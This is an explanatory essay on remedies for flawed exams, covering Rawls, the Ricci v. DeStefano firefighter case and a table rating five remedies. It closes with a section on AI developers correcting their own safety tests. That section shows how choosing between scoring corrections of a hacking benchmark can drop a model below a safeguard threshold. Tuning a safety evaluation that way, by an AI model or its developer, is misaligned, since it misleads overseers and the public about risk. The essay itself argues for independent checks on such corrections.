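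An authority can protect people from some of the consequences of a correction without letting them keep the qualification. The UK doctors in higher training kept their posts, and the Federation removed the failed attempt from their records, but they still had to pass the exam. This works when a senior colleague actually supervises the person until the resit. If the person normally works alone, the authority would have to arrange supervision or restrict their work.

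Where places are limited, the organisation at fault can pay for more, so that correcting a false fail doesn't take a place from somebody else. NHS England funded extra training posts after the physicians' exam error but opened them to all applicants, so the doctors who had lost their place in the earlier round had to compete for them.

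## What makes a remedy legitimate

People can agree on the corrected scores and still disagree about the remedy. After the UK physicians' exam error, the examiners, the training bodies and the doctors' union argued over resits, posts and compensation for the 283 affected doctors. They were judging remedies by different standards, and a remedy that meets one can violate another.

### Five standards

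Examiners who put accuracy first give each person the result a sound test would have given. A licence exists to certify competence, so a wrong result has no value in itself, whoever benefits from it. A corrected score also doesn't depend on who complains loudest or has the best lawyer.

Equal treatment means applying the same rule to everyone in the same position. Examiners can do this even when they don't know the true scores, which is why California could defend a single passing score for all candidates. Deciding who is in the same position is harder, because a candidate whose software crashed ten times was affected very differently from one who only lost the highlighting tool.

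The reliance standard protects what people have built on a result in good faith. English law applies a similar doctrine, legitimate expectations, to promises by public authorities. An authority may have to follow a procedure it promised, and sometimes must also deliver a promised benefit. In a 1999 case, a health authority promised a severely disabled woman, Miss Coughlan, a home for life, then decided to close the home. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be an abuse of power, because no public interest outweighed the unfairness to her.

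A pass letter is a weaker promise than that one. Examiners promise to pass people who meet the standard, and a doctor who received a false pass did not meet it. The public interest in patient safety also favors withdrawing the pass, but the doctor has a good claim to a hearing first.

Third parties include patients, airline passengers and people competing for a limited number of places. They have the least say, since future patients don't attend hearings or hire lawyers, and can't check a professional's exam record. The exam often exists to protect them.

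The body that chooses the remedy should have the authority to do so. If a scoring contractor quietly lowers the passing score for a bar exam, it changes who may practise law, a decision the state gave to somebody else. People who disagree about accuracy and fairness still need a decision they can accept, and they are more likely to accept one from the proper body.

### Why a fair exam can give a wrong result

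In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls compared different kinds of fair procedure. If one person cuts a cake and takes the last slice, the procedure reliably produces equal slices, which is the right result. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice, because the right result is to convict the defendant only if guilty, but no set of rules can guarantee it. In a fair lottery nobody deserves the prize beforehand, so any result is just if the organisers actually hold the draw as announced.

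An exam, like a trial, can follow a fair procedure and still reach the wrong result. A competent candidate near the passing score may fail through chance error, but because everyone ran the same risk, the candidate can claim only the usual opportunity to resit. A candidate who fails because of a wrong answer key has a stronger complaint, since the examiners had committed to marking correct answers as correct and failed to do so.

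The remedy will be imperfect too. Some competent people will fail any retest, so their failures alone don't make the retest unfair. To show that it is unfair, a critic has to show that the examiners could have avoided the errors or that they spread the risk of error unfairly.

Near the cutoff of a competitive exam, selection is close to a lottery among people of almost equal ability. Nobody can say with confidence which of them deserve the last places, so fairness depends heavily on following the announced rules. Changing those rules after the results are known is therefore especially contentious.

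### New Haven's discarded exam

The US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose from such a change. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a testing company, IOS, $100,000 to develop the exams. IOS interviewed officers, rode along with them on duty and wrote 100 multiple-choice questions for each rank. The written exam counted for 60% of the score and an oral exam for 40%, as the city's contract with the firefighters' union required. The city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers, so ten people were eligible for the eight lieutenant posts and nine for the seven captain posts.

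| Exam | Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | In line for immediate promotion |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 10 |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | 7 |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 2 |

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from intentionally treating people differently because of race. It also prohibits tests with a disparate impact unless they are job-related and necessary for the business. Under federal guidelines, a pass rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. On the lieutenant exam, Black candidates passed at 54% of the white candidates' rate. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't.

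The city's Civil Service Board held five public meetings in early 2004. Officials gave the board lists of the candidates' races and scores, without names. Frank Ricci, a dyslexic firefighter who didn't yet know his result, said he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day and spent more than $1,000 buying books and paying a neighbour to record them. Other firefighters called the questions outdated or irrelevant to New Haven. The board split two to two, so the results did not take effect. Ricci and 17 others, all but one of them white, sued.

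The firefighters won by five votes to four. Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the city had acted because of race, whatever its aim. An employer may do that only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A gap in pass rates is not enough without strong evidence that the test was not properly job-related, or that the employer had refused an equally valid test with less impact. The majority found no such evidence on either point. The city had never asked IOS for the technical report their contract provided for, and the only outside witness who had studied the exams in detail thought the questions were relevant.

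Kennedy also wrote that such exams create "legitimate expectations". The firefighters could expect the city to judge them on the terms it had set, though not to promote them. An employer may consider how a test will affect different racial groups while designing it, but has much less freedom once people have taken it.

In a dissent joined by three other Supreme Court justices, Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that an employer should be able to discard a test if it has good cause to believe the test would not survive a legal challenge. She objected that the majority's standard practically required an employer to prove a case against itself. She also noted that nobody had a right to promotion and that the city had promoted nobody else instead. In her view, an expectation based on a bad test was not legitimate. The IOS representative had admitted that the exams did not try to measure command presence,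 an important quality in a fire officer. The 60/40 weighting came from a two-decade-old union contract. In a 1996 survey, the median weight of written exams was 30% among cities that still used them, and nearly two-thirds of all the cities surveyed used job simulations.

Ginsburg's criticisms of the exam are persuasive, but the city knew about the weighting before anyone took it. A useful check is whether the city would have discarded the exam for the same faults if different people had scored highest. That check isn't decisive here, since under disparate-impact law a mediocre test becomes unlawful partly because of its results by race. Officials still need evidence of a fault in the test itself, and the city had gathered little.

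The justices also disagreed about who had really made the decision. Samuel Alito, agreeing with the majority, cited an email in which the mayor's aide told officials they had to "deliberate and arrive there". The mayor had also planned to overrule the board if it accepted the results. Ginsburg replied that the mayor needed such a plan because the board was independent, and that both members who voted against the results had sworn they acted in good faith.

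New Haven promoted firefighters on the old results later in 2009 and settled with Ricci's group for about $2 million in 2011, according to Business Insurance (2011). Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter who was not promoted, had sued in 2009 over the 60/40 weighting. Courthouse News reported that an appeals court let his case continue, although the court's chief judge sympathised with the city, which had to defend results the Supreme Court had ordered it to accept.

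In a later ruling in *Briscoe v. New Haven*, Judge Haight discussed a 2010 Supreme Court decision about a firefighters' exam in Chicago. The city had used a 1995 exam for 11 rounds of hiring, and the Supreme Court held that applicants could challenge each use of the cutoff score separately. The same reasoning is useful outside employment law, since an authority that keeps using a flawed result is making new decisions and cannot treat all its decisions as past.

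The law is still in dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government, concluded in June that the federal guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that the opinion relies on *Ricci*. The opinion does not bind courts, and the National Law Review notes that it does not change Title VII.

### Choosing a remedy without seeing who benefits

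New Haven's lawyers argued that the city could have used other scoring rules. Weighting the written exam at 30% would have put two Black candidates in line for lieutenant and one for captain. Rounding scores to whole numbers and treating ties as one rank would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible for the vacant lieutenant and captain posts. Either rule might have been reasonable if the city had chosen it before the exam, but choosing one afterwards meant choosing particular firefighters.

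The same problem arises whenever examiners can see the effects of each option, even if they are honest. A board member who knows that deleting question 37 would let a promising trainee pass will probably find the arguments for deletion more convincing.

Rules fixed in advance are the best protection against self-serving remedies. An exam board can announce how it will treat a question with no right answer, how it will adjust the passing score and which way it will round. It can't write a formula for every software failure, but it can settle who will decide, on what evidence and how soon. Candidates should have a say in these rules, because an organisation may otherwise write them to suit itself.

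When no rule covers the fault, examiners can choose a remedy without seeing individual outcomes. An analyst gives subject experts the question, the share of candidates who chose each option, and a measure of how well the question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. The experts decide whether the question is flawed and how to treat it before anyone calculates who passes. Removing names alone isn't enough. New Haven's board had no names, but it knew each candidate's race, and the dispute was about race.

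Someone still has to look at the results before they are released, because an absurd pass rate may reveal another mistake. That person should be able to reopen the decision only for a stated reason, such as a calculation error or evidence of unlawful discrimination. Otherwise the examiners could repeat the blind stage until they liked the outcome.

An outside decision-maker helps when the organisation at fault would benefit from a particular remedy. Ofqual played this role when it objected to Cambridge English's plan to lower only some of the inflated IELTS results. However, outsiders know less about the exam and may depend on the organisation for information or fees. An independent review is also unlikely to change much if it is published after everyone has been told to resit.

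Published reasons let people compare the decision with earlier ones, especially if the examiners say how many people would gain and lose under each option. But published reasons don't reveal motives. New Haven held its hearings in public, and the justices still disagreed about whether the deliberation was genuine.

An appeal can correct mistakes about one person that a general rule misses, such as a lost page of notes. But people who passed by mistake don't appeal, and the patients they might harm don't know they have a reason to. Appeals therefore protect candidates much better than third parties.

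### How common remedies compare

The table rates five remedies against the five standards. The ratings assume that the examiners carry out each remedy competently.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Equal treatment | Reliance | Third parties | Proper authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a question with no right answer | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Strong | Strong |
| Lowering the passing score for everyone | Weak | Mixed | Strong | Weak | Mixed |
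| Retesting everyone affected | Strong | Mixed | Weak | Strong | Mixed |
| Revoking a licence | Mixed | Strong | Weak | Strong | Mixed |
| Withdrawing a benchmark | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Weak | Weak |

There is a good case for deleting an unanswerable question from the scoring, because points on it don't measure competence and the same rule applies to everyone. Examiners normally have the power to decide which questions count. The public loses little unless the question was one of the few on an essential topic. The weak point is that a candidate who has already received a pass, and relied on it, may drop just below the passing score.

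Lowering the passing score takes away no one's pass, so it respects the reliance of people who have already passed. It is inaccurate and only partly equal, because it gives the same help to everyone, however much the flaw hurt them. The public also has to accept that more people who should have failed will pass. Examiners need the consent of whoever controls the standard, which in California was the state's Supreme Court.

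Retesting gives new evidence of competence, which is good for accuracy and for the public, but it is hard on people who have already acted on a pass. It also doesn't treat candidates fully equally, because some have had more time to study and others can't return. Examiners can usually offer a retest on their own authority, but they need a clear rule or a court's approval to make one compulsory, because that means cancelling results that look valid.

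Revocation treats a person with a false pass the same as others who scored equally badly, and it protects the public immediately, but it does the most harm to people who relied on the pass. Its accuracy is mixed because a corrected score may not reflect the person's competence now, even if it correctly measures their performance on the exam day. The exam provider often cannot revoke a licence, so the licensing body has to do it, and it should hear from the person first.

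Withdrawing a benchmark prevents new misleading scores but doesn't correct the old ones. All developers lose the benchmark, but those who did well on it may keep advertising their old scores. Customers can keep the model they chose, but they no longer know whether they chose well. If the benchmark tested safety, the public has less evidence about a model that is still in use. Whoever withdraws the benchmark also has limited authority, because others can keep using it, as with SWE-Bench Pro.

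These ratings shouldn't simply be added up. The greater the danger from a false pass, the more protecting third parties should outweigh reliance. Proper authority can't be weighed against the other standards, because high ratings on them don't give a body powers it lacks.

### When a developer corrects its own safety test

Different bodies usually handle different parts of a licensing exam. In California, a contractor analysed the questions, a committee chose the passing score and a court approved that score. By contrast, an AI developer may pay for a safety test, run it, correct it and then rely on the corrected result to release its own model.

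Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that leading AI companies largely control what evaluators test, who pays them and which findings become public. Outsiders who want to check a result need the developer's cooperation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats.

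This lets a developer choose a convenient correction. In the earlier example of 50 hacking tasks, removing the eight broken ones raised the model's score to 27/42, or 64%, above the 60% threshold for strict safeguards. If the developer instead repairs the eight tasks and the model solves two of them, the score is 29/50, or 58%, and the safeguards don't apply. Repairing the tasks is arguably the better method because it keeps the whole test. But if the developer calculated both scores before choosing, outsiders can't tell whether it chose the method on its merits or because of the score it produced.

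*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper in favour of outside audits, describes a structural conflict of interest that includes pressure on safety teams to test less or to approve a model early to meet a deadline. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further and calls self-evaluation by developers "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". Developers sometimes act against their commercial interests, as when Anthropic lowered its BrowseComp scores or OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The conflict of interest doesn't prove that any particular correction is wrong, but outsiders can't know how many faults a developer noticed and left alone.

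Developers can reply that they have access and expertise, since they hold the logs and unreleased versions of the model and their staff know how to bring out its abilities. An outsider with two weeks and limited access could miss a fault or introduce a new one. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which argues for independent evaluation, concedes that developers' published evaluations are often sophisticated and transparent, and that regulators rarely have the knowledge to design such tests.

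This is a good reason for developers to do much of the repair work, but a weaker one for giving them the final say. Developers have the most access partly because they decide who else gets it. Outsiders also have relevant expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that government institutes in the UK and US found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that thousands of outside researchers can look for problems that a developer's own staff, whose backgrounds are less varied, might miss.

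Arrangements for outside checks are developing quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. They want to separate the people who pay for evaluations from those who carry them out. Their concern about publication is reasonable, even though their organisations work on independent evaluation and might benefit from more demand for it.

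New state laws only partly provide for independent checks. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits on catastrophic risk. California will approve independent verifiers but won't require developers to use them. A yearly audit could also come months after a developer has corrected a test and relaxed its safeguards.

People harmed by a wrongly released model cannot appeal the safety test's result, and the developer that ran the test has only a weak claim that the result should stand because it relied on it. Protecting third parties should therefore count for more in remedying a flawed safety test than in remedying most flawed exams.

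A developer could treat corrections differently depending on their direction. If a correction makes a model look more dangerous, the developer should add safeguards immediately. If it makes the model look safer, the developer should keep the existing safeguards until an outsider has checked the correction. This is roughly a hold-harmless rule that protects the public instead of the developer. It would sometimes delay useful work for no good reason, so the outside check would need a deadline to limit the delay.

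A correction is also easier to believe when outsiders confirm it. Artificial Analysis, for example, dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI retracted its advice to use the benchmark. For safety tests, a regulator with the power to order a rerun could act on behalf of people who have no way to appeal. The regulator would need outsiders to report suspected faults, and in March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates called for legal protection for people who look for such faults.
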